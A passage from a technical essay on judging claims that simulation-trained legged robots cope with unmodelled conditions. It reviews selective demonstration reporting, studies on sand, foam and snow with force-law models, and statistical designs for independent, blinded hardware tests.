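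There is a strong case that OpenAI reported its counted trials candidly. Its blog post gives the 60% success rate and the 20% rate for the hardest scrambles in the opening paragraphs and again near the end. The team noted that its randomly drawn scramble "was not cherry-picked". It also published its 0% result with cameras alone and the sharp drop in its older policy's performance on the modified hand. A team trying to hide failures would have left these out. The BBC couldn't verify the performance independently and pointed out that the paper had not been peer reviewed, but the experts it spoke to did not dispute the details.

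However, none of the disclosures cover the disturbances. In public, critics focused on the title, which any careful reader of the paper could correct, and largely ignored the claim about disturbances, for which OpenAI had published no numbers.

### When one success is enough

Defenders of demonstrations can fairly reply that some claims need only one case. Lee and colleagues write that, before their work, one could believe that the limits of simulators fundamentally constrained what a simulator-trained robot could do. Nobody could simulate mud or snow well enough for training, so perhaps no such robot could cross them. One genuine crossing refutes that, however many falls went unreported. That crossing was the evidence engineers needed in 2020 to decide whether the approach was worth pursuing.

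The reply works only for claims that something can happen, such as "a policy trained on rigid ground can cross snow" or "the policy can perform multiple flips with a glove on". "The controller reliably trots through mud" and "the system can handle unexpected situations" are claims about how often a robot succeeds or how many kinds of situation it can handle, and selective reporting weakens the evidence for them, as the likelihood ratios show. Reports often move from the first kind of claim to the second within a page. A reader can add "at least once" to each claim and check whether the report's conclusion still follows.

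An existence claim also requires that the single case be what it appears to be. Footage of a remotely operated or computer-generated robot is not evidence of what a policy can do. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) tested whether nationally representative samples from six countries could tell real robot videos from computer-generated ones, and autonomous robots from remotely operated ones. Viewers were right 62% of the time about the images and 52.4% of the time about the control, where guessing would give about 50%. Undisclosed computer graphics and remote control also led them to overestimate what the robots could do. A short factual label improved their judgement on both questions. There is no sign that OpenAI or the ANYmal team faked anything, but with a new report from an unfamiliar company, it is worth first looking for a statement of who or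 what was controlling the robot.

Some researchers also publish their failures. Kumar and colleagues, for example, reported the A1's failures on hiking-trail stairs and rubble. A team that dropped bad results would have dropped the stairs first, since they were not essential to the argument. Reporting them therefore makes heavy selection less likely in the other outdoor results, including the perfect scores on sand and mud, though it can't replace the missing trial counts.

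### What studies of reporting have measured

The evidence on reporting practice in robot learning mostly concerns what papers omit. The list of missing details in *Physical AI* is based on a critique, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), by researchers at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute. One item on that list, a description of the failures, is especially useful for judging selection, because someone who records how the robot failed has usually kept track of how often. The researchers recommend such descriptions alongside several measures of performance and a statistical analysis.

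Later surveys suggest that practice has changed little. Arkhangelskiy gives details of 13 papers published from 2023 to 2025. NVIDIA's researchers tested GR00T N1 on five objects with three real trials each. The developers of π0, another policy that follows written instructions, ran about ten trials per task and gave partial credit. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* finds gaps in larger efforts as well. RoboArena, a project at seven institutions, compares policies in hundreds of double-blind pairings, which protect against cherry-picking by keeping the people who run and judge the trials from favouring one side. But its published results don't include confidence intervals or the number of trials per policy.

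All of these studies examine published attempts. None of them measures how many attempts robotics teams leave out, and a brief search found no study that does, so the size of the effect is a guess in each case. A direct measurement would compare a laboratory's complete log of robot runs with what it later published. The 2026 study of demonstration videos tested labels about computer graphics and remote control. A label such as "third take of eleven" would be just as short, and viewers could use it with the formulas above to calculate how strong the clip is as evidence.

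## Comparing with policies trained on the condition itself

Even a complete log of attempts would show only how often a robot crossed a patch of sand. A robot that crossed slowly, dragging its feet, would be logged as a success. Engineers can find out how well it coped by running a second policy, trained in a simulator that modelled the sand, on the same robot and the same ground. The second policy gives a rough idea of what the robot's body can do there. If both policies fail, the motors or the feet may be the limit. If the policy trained only on hard ground matches the other in speed and energy use, it has lost little by never practising on sand.

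Research groups have made this comparison mostly on soft ground, especially granular ground such as sand, gravel and loose soil.

### How sand differs from a slippery floor

A simulated rigid floor pushes back with whatever force keeps the foot at the surface, and it resists sliding with up to that force times the friction coefficient. Lowering the coefficient makes the floor more slippery, but the floor still carries the robot's full weight. Sand carries weight only after the foot sinks into it, and its support grows with depth.

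The support also depends on which way the foot is moving. Vyas (2026), in *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface*, simulates a moon robot with a law that Li, Zhang and Goldman published in 2013, after experiments in which researchers pushed a plate through grains and measured the forces. With the law's standard coefficients, a horizontal plate feels the following forces for each square centimetre of its area and each centimetre of depth:

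- Moving straight down, it gets 1.00 newton of upward support.
- Sliding sideways, it gets 0.375 newtons of support and 0.136 newtons of drag.
- Moving straight up, it feels a downward pull of 0.25 newtons.

A foot that begins to slide therefore loses more than 60% of its support. To carry the same load while sliding, it must sink about 2.7 times as deep. On a slippery floor a sliding foot stays at the same height, so a policy trained only on such floors has never had to handle slipping and sinking together.

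Sand also absorbs energy, so a leg that pushes into it gets little of that energy back. *Virtual Energy Management for Physical Energy Savings in a Legged Robot*, a study of a hopping robot, describes loose grains as roughly a one-directional spring with damping that grows with the square of the speed. A hind foot may also land in the hole a front foot left.

*Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* (2026) compares simulated walks with measurements of a real robot to test whether simpler floors can stand in for sand. An ordinary rigid floor did not reproduce the measured speeds. A soft floor, which the researchers made by weakening the contact settings in a standard simulator, let the feet sink but made the robot too fast. Adding a payload made the simulated robot slightly faster on an almost frictionless floor and steadily slower on the soft one. The researchers judged their own sand model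 the best match for speed and sinking together.

### A force law for loose ground

Kamohara and colleagues trained a humanoid with a three-dimensional relative of the plate law, known as resistive force theory. The simulator divides the surface of the foot into small patches, calculates the force on each patch below the surface, and adds them up:

$$\mathbf F=\int_S k\,|z|\,(\mathbf N+s\,\mathbf T)\,dS,\qquad k=f\rho g$$

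Here $S$ is the buried part of the foot and $|z|$ is the depth of a patch. The ground's strength $k$ is the product of the material's density $\rho$, gravity $g$ and a factor $f$. The vector $\mathbf N$ acts perpendicular to the patch and $\mathbf T$ acts along it. Both depend only on the directions in which the patch faces, the patch moves and gravity acts. The number $s$ is 1 unless the force along the patch would exceed the friction coefficient of the foot's surface times the perpendicular force. In that case $s$ reduces the force along the patch to that limit.

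The factor $f$ describes how strongly the grains resist sliding past one another. It is given by $f = 894\tilde\mu^3-386\tilde\mu^2+89\tilde\mu$, where $\tilde\mu$ is the tangent of the material's internal friction angle. At 20 degrees $f$ is about 24, and at 30 degrees it is about 95. At equal density, the 30-degree material resists nearly four times as strongly, and a flat foot sinks about a quarter as deep.

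The force in this law does not depend on how fast the foot moves. Luo and colleagues object that such laws mainly suit slow movements, because a fast foot packs grains beneath it and has to push that extra mass along. Their model divides the sole into 154 elements, and under each one a cone of packed grains grows as the foot goes down. Kadokawa and colleagues also list resistive force theory among the models in which a change to the ground, such as a footprint, does not last until the next contact. A policy "trained on sand" has therefore trained on an approximation that leaves out some of what real sand does.

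### A humanoid on volleyball sand and basalt

Kamohara and colleagues compared three policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid of about 35 kg. The rigid-trained policy was trained with plain reinforcement learning on the simulator's standard hard floor. The sand-trained policy was trained the same way on ground that followed the force law. The adaptive policy was trained on the same modelled sand, with the addition of a teacher and a network that estimates the ground's stiffness from recent sensor readings. The researchers used dynamics randomization and list the parameters on a project page, but their paper does not specify which ranges they used for the rigid-trained policy.

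The simulated tests used a more detailed model, which treats the sand as a continuum, with 100 episodes per material at commanded speeds from 1.0 to 2.5 metres per second. An episode failed if the robot fell, tilted more than 45 degrees or did not finish the course within ten seconds. On the real robot, an episode failed if the G1 couldn't stay upright and a person had to step in.

| Ground | Rigid-trained policy | Sand-trained and adaptive policies |
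|---|---|---|
| Simulated basalt | 98% | 100% |
| Simulated sand | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated poppy seeds | 0% | 100% |
| Real dry sand (volleyball court) | Kept up to 1.0 m/s, much worse at 1.5 m/s, failed above that | Stable up to 2.5 m/s |
| Real basalt | Failed at every speed from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s | Walked at every speed |

The simulation got the order of difficulty wrong for the policy trained on rigid ground. In simulation, that policy walked easily on basalt and could not walk on sand, but the real robot walked on sand and fell on basalt. Kamohara and colleagues explain that the real basalt was rougher and less uniform than the court. They name slopes and wavy ground as future work, so none of the three policies seems to have been trained on uneven terrain. The two trained on simulated sand still handled the basalt, perhaps because feet sinking unevenly into sand provided similar training.

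The simulated results may also overstate how well the policies trained on the force law perform, because the law's coefficients come from simulated plates in the same kind of continuum model that the researchers used for the test. The hardware tests on real sand don't have this problem, so their results are more convincing, but the researchers don't report how many times they ran each policy at each speed.

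The rigid-trained policy also lacked things that helped the ANYmal and the A1. It had no teacher and no network to estimate the ground from recent readings, and it had probably never walked over hills or steps. The study did not include a policy that had all of these advantages but had trained only on hard ground. The comparison therefore shows that plain reinforcement learning on a hard floor prepares a robot poorly for running on sand, but not how much performance a better rigid-trained policy would have lost.

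Training on the condition did not guarantee a good walk either, even when the policy stayed upright. In simulation, the adaptive policy lifted its feet about 9 cm on firm material and up to 16 cm on soft material. To test the real robot, the researchers built a pile of loose sand and commanded a speed of 0.5 metres per second. The sand-trained policy without the stiffness estimate repeatedly dragged its feet through the pile, with sudden spikes in joint torque, while the adaptive policy kept its feet clear.

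### Foam, rubber and grass

Luo and colleagues measured both survival and performance in a two-legged robot, the EngineAI SA01. During training, they varied the stiffness of the modelled ground from 8 to 1,400 newtons per metre, along with its friction, the robot's mass and the delays in its motors. On the real robot, the policy completed ten cycles of walking forward and back at 1.2 metres per second without failing on each of seven surfaces: a rigid floor, rubber tiles, three grades of foam, grass and sand. Ten cycles without a failure on one surface are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% there.

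Most of the soft surfaces differed from the modelled material, because foam and rubber are not made of grains and they spring back. At best, training covered only their effects on the robot.

The researchers then took policies trained on other ground models, including the simulator's ordinary rigid floor, and ran them on one grade of foam. With these policies, the robot lifted its feet too little and either lost its balance or hit its joint limits. The text gives the foam's density as 45, the middle grade, but the caption of the results figure gives 25, which is not one of the three grades they list. They don't say how they randomized the rigid floor for this baseline.

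For a tougher comparison, they used two published methods. One, HT-2, is the method that Radosavovic and colleagues used to take the Digit humanoid hiking. The other, Clock, guides the gait with a timing signal. On the SA01, Luo and colleagues measured the cost of transport, for which lower is better:

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Policy of Luo and colleagues | HT-2 | Clock | Extra cost of HT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
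| 0.3 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 54% |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.42 | 30% |

The other two policies also walked at every speed, so counting only falls might have made all three look equally robust. HT-2 used roughly a third more energy, which shortens the distance a robot can walk on a battery. Its peak joint torque was also 31% higher at 0.9 metres per second and 4% higher at 1.2.

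However, Luo and colleagues don't state what ground the robot was walking on for the table's results, which is a serious gap. If it was hard floor, the extra energy would be weak evidence about soft ground. They also describe Clock inconsistently, in one place as a method that varies the springiness of the ground and in another as one trained on rigid surfaces. Their simulated figures for keeping to the commanded speed are mixed, although they claim an overwhelming advantage. At a command of 0.6 metres per second, HT-2 walked at 0.61 and their own policy at 0.57.

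### Four-legged robots on tiles, beaches and simulated moon dust

*Quadruped Locomotion on Non-Rigid Terrain using Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2021), the earliest of these studies, has no baseline trained on rigid ground. It was done entirely in simulation. The ground was made of 20 cm wide tiles, each on a spring, that sank between 2 and 5 cm under a standing robot of about 25 kg. Springs return energy and rebound, so the ground behaved more like a stiff trampoline than like sand.

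The study shows that variation in soft ground makes a policy cautious, much as variation in friction does. Kim and Lee compared how high the policies aimed to place the right front foot, relative to a squatting pose. A policy that specialized in 2 cm sinking aimed for 6.9 cm, and one that specialized in 5 cm aimed for 14.4 cm. When the stiffness changed every two metres during training, the policy aimed for about 13 cm on both kinds of ground, as if all of it were the softest. When it changed every eight metres, the policy learned to place its hind feet differently on soft and firm tiles, though not as well as the specialist did on the softest ones.

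In 2023, Choi, Ji and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, reported in *Science Robotics* that they had trained a control policy on simulated sand and run it on a real four-legged robot called Raibo. A KAIST thesis with the same title, *Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain*, argues that policies from ordinary simulators are "still not applicable" on soft ground, "especially at high speed", because reinforcement learning works poorly outside the conditions it trained on. According to Popular Science's *This Korean robodog proves running on sand isn’t just for ‘Baywatch’*, Raibo ran along a beach at about 3 metres per second with its feet completely buried. The same policy also ran on grass and a running track.

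Choi said in a statement that contact experience with deforming ground is "essential" for such terrain. This is too strong if it means that robots can't cross the terrain without that experience, because the ANYmal and the A1 crossed mud and sand without it. The claim is more plausible for running. The beach run shows how a policy trained on modelled sand can perform, but not how fast a policy trained on rigid ground could have run on the same beach.

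In the moon study, Vyas trained one policy on hard ground, with a friction coefficient varied between 0.3 and 1.0, and another on loose soil, with the same rewards. Each policy then walked only on its own type of ground, in simulation. At 0.2 metres per second, walking took about 43 joules per metre on soil and about 36 on hard ground. At 0.4 metres per second, both took about 25. These figures reflect both the difficulty of the ground and the skill of the policy, so they can't show how much worse a policy trained on hard ground would do on soil than one trained there.

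On hard ground the robot took long strides and relied on a firm push when the foot landed, while on soil it took shorter strides and kept its feet down longer because hard landings made them slide. A policy could not learn the soil gait from scratch, because unstable contacts early in training left it shuffling in tiny steps, so Vyas had to start from a policy that could already walk on hard ground. Kamohara and colleagues did something similar by starting with a hard floor close to the surface and lowering it as the robot improved.

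### Why the ANYmal and the A1 got through

Differences in speed account for much of the apparent conflict between these results and the reports from 2020 and 2021, in which rigid-trained robots walked through mud and sand. The ANYmal averaged less than half a metre per second on moss, mud and vegetation, and the A1's training rewarded speeds only up to 0.35 metres per second. On the volleyball court, the rigid-trained humanoid followed its commands about as well as the others up to 1.0 metre per second. Kamohara and colleagues attribute this to the smaller forces on the feet at low speed. A slow robot also has more time to correct a slip.

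The robots also had different tasks. The ANYmal received a direction and chose its own speed, so it could slow down in deep mud and still succeed. In the simulated humanoid tests, a robot that slowed down could run out of time. At the ANYmal's pace on moss, the humanoid would have covered only 4.5 metres in the ten seconds allowed. The zeros in simulated sand may therefore include some robots that stayed upright. On the real court, success meant staying upright, and the rigid-trained policy did much better. Jumping depends even more on the ground. In simulation, a rigid-trained policy failed to jump from sand because its feet slipped before take-off, while one trained on the force law succeeded.

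Sinking depth also matters, and the humanoid study gives the best evidence of how much. Kamohara and colleagues also compared policies trained on three models of soft ground. All three completed every circular walk, on both flat and rough ground. On sand 30 cm deep with an internal friction angle of only 20 degrees, their success rates were 85%, 8% and 3%. Tests on a few centimetres of sand can therefore miss differences that appear at greater depth. Nobody has published how deep the ANYmal sank in its mud or the A1 in its sand, so a reader can't tell which case they resemble.

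The ANYmal had an advantage because it stepped higher. Luo and colleagues attribute the failures on foam to feet that didn't lift far enough. The ANYmal lifted a front foot nearly 13 cm even on flat ground, compared with 9 cm for the adaptive humanoid on firm material. It could therefore clear a shallow hole without having learned about sinking.

A larger foot sinks less, but a long sole can tilt if it sinks unevenly. Suppose a 35 kg humanoid stands on one sole of 200 square centimetres, and the 12 kg A1 stands on two feet with 10 square centimetres of contact each. By the plate law with its standard coefficients, the humanoid sinks about 1.7 cm and the A1 about 6 cm. But if the humanoid's heel sinks 1 cm deeper than its toe on a 20 cm sole, the foot tilts by about 3 degrees, and the ankle has to compensate while the other leg is in the air. If a quadruped's front feet sink 1 cm deeper than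 hind feet half a metre behind them, its body tilts by about 1 degree. Foot size also matters when choosing a ground model. Kamohara and colleagues tried the model that Choi's team had used for Raibo, which treats a foot as a single point of contact, and left it out of their main results because the large-footed humanoid slipped too much.

Walking on two legs makes the problem harder, but a policy trained on rigid ground can still succeed. Digit, which weighs more than the G1, walked on sand and mud after training on uneven hard ground. Like the ANYmal's policy, Digit's had memory and was trained on varied terrain. The G1 policy trained on rigid ground seems to have lacked both.

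### Who chose the losing policy

Researchers who present a new ground model also choose, train and tune the baseline policies they compare it with. Selection can therefore make a policy trained on rigid ground look worse than it is, just as it can make a demonstration look better. A team usually spends months adjusting rewards until its own method works. If it then trains the rigid-ground baseline once with the same rewards, the comparison still favours its own method, because the rewards were tuned for that method.

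Vyas found that rewards producing a good walk on hard ground failed on loose soil, and that finding a set that worked on both took further tuning. Rewards that suit sand can probably also hold back a policy on a hard floor. Luo and colleagues trained every policy for the same number of episodes, which is a sensible precaution but does not show whether each policy had suitable rewards.

Researchers also choose their test conditions. Kamohara and colleagues say they picked the circular walks and the deep sand "to highlight the performance difference" between ground models. That was reasonable, because a test that every policy passes can't rank them. But a result of 85% against 8% in a condition picked to bring out the difference is a poor estimate of the difference on an ordinary beach.

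The policy that scored 8% had trained on the ground model of Luo and colleagues, who had used the model from Choi's team as one of their weaker baselines. In each paper, the newest model performed best. The 8% doesn't necessarily contradict the ten faultless cycles on real sand, because the robots, the tuning and probably the depth of the sand were different. The policy that scored 8% also completed every walk on the easier simulated ground.

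## Running a test that would settle the matter

In the soft-ground studies, the same researchers developed the new method, trained the policies it was compared with, chose the ground and judged the results. In a convincing test of how policies trained in randomized simulation handle conditions that were never simulated, the developers supply the policies, and outside testers choose the conditions, run the robot and score the results. This takes about seven days for one robot and one condition.

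### Freezing the policy and drawing the conditions

Before anyone names a test condition, the team freezes everything it could later adjust, including the network weights, the joint stiffness and the software on the robot. It publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the frozen files that changes if anyone edits them. It also publishes the quantities it varied in training and their ranges, so that outsiders can check whether training covered a condition. Without the freeze, the team could make a small adjustment after a fall on the first day, and the second day would test a policy tuned to that condition.

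The team should train each policy several times, because the same training can produce quite different controllers. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) did this at ANYbotics, which makes the ANYmal robot. They trained three policies with each of three ways of choosing practice situations in simulation, then tested the final version of every policy, without using results on the robot to select the best ones. Each of the nine policies crossed a 25 cm high step 100 times. With their own method, a lower leg hit the step in an average of 10.7 of 100 crossings, compared with 25.7 for the standard method and 29.0 for a stronger competing method. Their method also had the fewest such crossings in each of the three sets of training runs, so one lucky run can't explain its lead.

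The testers write a list of conditions, keep it from the team until after the freeze, and draw from it at random before anyone has tried a condition on the robot. The list might include loose materials, faults in the robot's body, and objects that push or cover it. In *RoboArena* (2025) and similar projects, evaluators at many sites make up their own tasks, so no single organisation can easily influence the result. But evaluators who choose their own tasks may still avoid those they expect the robot to fail, and drawing at random removes that choice.

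The number of conditions to draw depends on what share of the list the policy is claimed to cope with. If it copes with a share $s$, the probability that it copes with all $n$ randomly drawn conditions is about $s^n$. Since $0.8^{14}=0.044$, 14 conditions without a failure rule out a share of 80% or less at 95% confidence. The testers need to define "copes" beforehand, for example as a certain success rate at a certain severity.

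### Raising the severity until the robot fails

Testing at only one level of difficulty can hide a real difference between training methods. Ovinnikov and colleagues also compared four methods on simulated stairs at six levels of speed and steepness. At the easiest level, all four succeeded in at least 99.98% of attempts. At the hardest, the best succeeded in 62.5% and the worst in 57.8%.

The testers therefore grade each condition on a physical scale, such as the depth of snow in centimetres or the number of degrees a strapped finger can still bend. They fix the levels in advance and raise them until the policies mostly fail. A standard curve then summarizes the results for each policy:

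$$P(\text{success}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(x-x_{50})/w}}$$

Here $x$ is the severity, $x_{50}$ is the severity at which the robot fails half the time, and $w$ describes how gradually the failure rate rises with severity. The curve assumes that more severe conditions are always harder, which may be false if, for example, shallow snow has an icy crust. The testers should also publish the raw counts.

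*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of robot policies, shows why the scale should be physical. Evaluators rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10, and success fell from 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 to 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. But they recorded the rating together with the result, so watching a robot fail may have made a task seem harder.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, is drafting a push test in which a swinging pendulum hits a legged robot. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, analysed hits of this kind on a Unitree Go2 and measured how far its position and heading had shifted once it was stable again. The pendulum's energy is its weight times the height it falls, so testers could make the push more severe by releasing it from higher up, and any laboratory could reproduce the same push.

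### Four policies in random order

The testers run four policies on the same robot:

- The full system, with randomization and memory.
- A policy trained the same way, but with every physical parameter fixed at its best estimate. Its deficit shows what randomization contributes.
- A policy trained from the start with only the current sensor readings. Its deficit shows what memory contributes. Switching off the full system's memory instead would exaggerate the deficit, as it did for RMA.
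- A policy trained in a simulator that models the condition. Its lead shows what the full system lost by never practising on it.

All four need the same amount of tuning, or the baselines will look worse than they are. They also need a safety check in simulation. When Kordos and colleagues removed the limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities from their training, the policy exceeded a limit in about 53% of time steps, compared with 0.5% for their complete method, and they classed it as unfit for a real robot. Testers should report such a policy as unsafe to run and leave its success rate blank.

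To keep the comparison fair, the testers can run the policies in bundles, as the Toyota researchers did in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. In each bundle, every policy runs once from the same starting situation, in random order. A weak battery or a change in the weather then affects all the policies about equally. Ovinnikov and colleagues ran their policies one after another instead, so motor wear during the test could have favoured whichever policy went first. *Intercepting the Future* (2026), a study of robots that handle moving objects, ran ten attempts at each speed and tested each method in a single session. Changes between days therefore could not affect a method's curve, but they could still affect the comparison between methods.

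### Scoring without knowing the policy

The success rule must cover time and human help as well as falls. *TTT-Parkour* (2026), a study of robots crossing obstacles, counts a run as a success if the robot reaches the end platform without falling or touching the ground. A test on snow could require the robot to cross five metres within a minute, without its body touching the snow or a person touching the robot. The reset rule specifies who smooths the snow between runs, how deep the snow must be, and what happens after a hardware fault.

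The test plan also needs a rule for policies that are too dangerous to keep testing. Nguyen and colleagues stopped one policy after a single trial and another after nine, then scored all 25 planned trials as failures, with a standard error of 0.0. Stopping was sensible, but one failed trial is compatible with a success rate of up to 97.5%, so the accurate entry for the first policy is "0 of 1, stopped for safety".

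People who don't know which policy ran then score the videos. A distinctive gait may reveal the policy, so the questions should be concrete and have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the body touched the snow. The Toyota researchers used questions like these and had other people rescore about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs. The two scorings disagreed on success in 2.31% of cases and on 6.25% of all questions.

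Scorers should record more than the main outcome. With the method of Ovinnikov and colleagues, the robot had 63% fewer lower-leg collisions than with the stronger rival method, but its feet scuffed the step about twice as often (29.0 times per 100 crossings against 14.3). Someone who chose the outcome after seeing the data could have ranked either method first.

Finally, the testers publish every run. The robot's software can number each start automatically, so a missing video leaves a gap in the numbering. This would be a large change from current practice. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands report how many trials their success rates are based on, and that no two of the 98 papers that state a success criterion use the same one.

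### How many trials are enough

By the reasoning behind the rule of three, testers need 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time, since $0.95^{59}=0.048$. Even a policy that fails only 2% of the time has just a 30% chance of passing this test. If the testers allow one failure, they need 93 runs, and the same policy passes 44% of the time. They must choose between the two plans before they start.

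Comparing two policies requires a different calculation. To distinguish success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each policy needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. For 90% and 60%, this gives $7.84\times0.33/0.09\approx29$, or about 30 in practice. Exact tests, which don't rely on this approximation, need closer to 40. With the ten runs that many papers use, an exact test would detect this 30-point gap only about 15% of the time.

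Testing four policies requires several comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm. If the testers compare the full system with each of the other three and divide the 5% risk of a false alarm equally among the comparisons, they need 39 runs per policy. Comparing all six pairs takes about 45 runs per policy. *AnyRank* (2026) points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies, and proposes shifting the allowed risk between comparisons instead of splitting it evenly.

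### Stopping early without cheating

Testers who watch results come in will want to stop when the answer looks clear, or to add runs when it is nearly clear. With an ordinary test, either habit raises the risk of a false alarm. Checking at five evenly spaced points raises that risk from 5% to about 14%. Chen and Weng explain that ordinary tests are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance.

Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data. Chen and Weng describe them as betting against the claim under test, which is easy to apply to pairs of runs. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets on the full system against, say, the policy without randomization. If both succeed or both fail in a bundle, the money stays the same. If only the full system succeeds, the money is multiplied by 1.5, and if only the other policy succeeds, it is multiplied by 0.5.

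If the two policies are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the money stays the same on average. By Jean Ville's theorem, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. The testers can stop as soon as they have 20 units. Eight wins without a loss are enough, because each win multiplies the money by 1.5 and $1.5^8\approx25.6$.

How much testing this bet saves depends on the gap between the two success rates. For rates of 90% and 10%, it needs about ten bundles on average, but for 90% and 60% it needs about 30, no fewer than the fixed plan. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, found the same pattern in real robot data. One policy had succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%, and sequential tests would have separated them after 17 to 23 trials each. For two policies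 with rates of 28% and 80%, the tests would have needed 7 to 14 trials each. In two comparisons where the rates differed by eight or nine points, the tests had not separated the policies after 100 trials each. In *Beyond Binary Success*, sequential tests on success-or-failure data from an earlier robot study would have cut the number of hardware trials by up to 50%.

### A worked example: a quadruped in snow

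Suppose the lottery picks snow. The testers prepare parallel five-metre lanes at five snow depths and randomly assign lanes to policies, so that no policy walks in another's tracks. In the first stage, each policy makes 12 runs at each depth, four with each of its three trained copies. The four policies make $5\times4\times12=240$ runs in total. The success rates below are invented to illustrate a possible result.

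| Policy | 5 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | 20 cm | 25 cm | Depth at which half the runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 30% | 22 cm |
| No randomization | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 10 cm |
| No memory | 95% | 80% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 16 cm |
| Trained on simulated snow | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 25 cm |

In the second stage, the testers choose the depth at which the full system succeeds about 90% of the time, here 15 cm, and make 39 new runs per policy, 13 with each copy. This adds 156 runs, for a total of 396. They need new runs because they chose the depth using the first-stage results.

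The snow runs take six minutes each, mostly spent smoothing the snow and moving the robot, for a total of about 40 hours. Each policy also crosses a bare lane every morning and evening, which adds 56 short runs, or about two hours, over seven days. These runs show whether the robot itself is changing and how much randomization helps on ordinary ground.

The invented rates imply about 146 failures. If half are falls and one fall in 25 breaks a part, the testers should expect about three repairs, so they need spare legs and preferably a second robot. The risk of damage also depends on the type of robot. According to *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), which reports on five forest campaigns, the researchers were confident they could use the ANYmal outdoors without risking damage because its design is rugged and sealed.

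Sequential testing would reduce the number of falls. With the 5% risk divided among three comparisons, each bet has to reach 60 units instead of 20. At 15 cm, the bet against the policy without randomization would reach 60 after about 15 bundles instead of 39, avoiding about 19 failures. The bet against the policy without memory would take about 40 bundles on average, so the testers would have to allow for more than 39 or accept that the comparison may end undecided.

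Even this test leaves some uncertainty. If the snow-trained policy succeeds in 95% of the second-stage runs and the full system in 90%, the difference is five points, plus or minus about 12. The testers could rule out a large advantage for training on snow, but not a moderate one. The snow-trained policy's performance also depends on how accurately the simulator models snow.

### How the test can still go wrong

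Once a policy has been tested in a condition, that condition is no longer new. If the policy fails in snow and the team retrains it, the next test needs newly drawn conditions, even if the team promises that it didn't use the results. The same applies if the team practises at the test site or sees the list of conditions early. Other teams also tend to add conditions from published tests to their simulators, so the list needs regular replacement.

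A week of falls can bend or loosen parts of the robot. Bundles spread the effect of this damage over all the policies but can't reveal it, while runs on the bare lane can. If those runs get worse, the testers should repair the robot and repeat the affected bundles for every policy.

If all four policies succeed at every depth, the snow was too shallow to test their robustness. A report should include at least one difficulty level at which the full system usually fails.

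The biggest limitation is time, since testing 14 conditions this way would take about 580 hours, or nearly 100 six-hour days. A faster plan would run only the full system on all 14 and compare all four policies on two or three of them.

### What comes closest in practice

A test with 396 runs in each of 14 conditions takes 5,544 runs, which robot laboratories can manage. Nguyen and colleagues carried out 5,699 paired comparisons, or about 11,400 runs, in 41 days in the autumn of 2026. They used up to 30 full-time operators and 124 sites, including homes, parks and factories. The evaluators didn't know which two policies they were comparing, and both policies ran on the same robot with the same objects and starting positions. By choosing the most informative pairs, the researchers could reach about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, instead of roughly 1,000.

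That project tested mostly object handling guided by cameras and written instructions. It included no versions of a policy with one ingredient removed and no physical severity scale. It can show which system is better, but not whether randomized simulation is the reason.

For walking robots, the experiment by Naik and colleagues on wet vinyl and an artificial lunar slope comes closest to such a test, because they alternated policies trained with and without randomization on the same ground. But they ran only ten trials per policy, chose the conditions themselves, and did not include a policy without memory or a severity scale. The 900 step crossings at ANYbotics are a better model for sample size, but a step is a familiar obstacle for a walking policy. *A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments* (2026), which covers robots on moving ground such as ships, says that repeatable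 physical tests and standard benchmarks for ordinary ground are only starting to appear. On moving ground, researchers still mostly design their own tests.

Public competitions such as the Subterranean Challenge are another source of independent evidence. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists an August 2026 event for robot hands with eight five-minute tasks and about 51 teams per task. Autonomous operation counted double. Such events compare whole systems, so a win may come from better motors or a better operator. They would be much more useful as evidence if organisers published every run, including falls and drops, and asked teams to declare what their simulators included. A brief search found no competition from 2025 or 2026 that does this.
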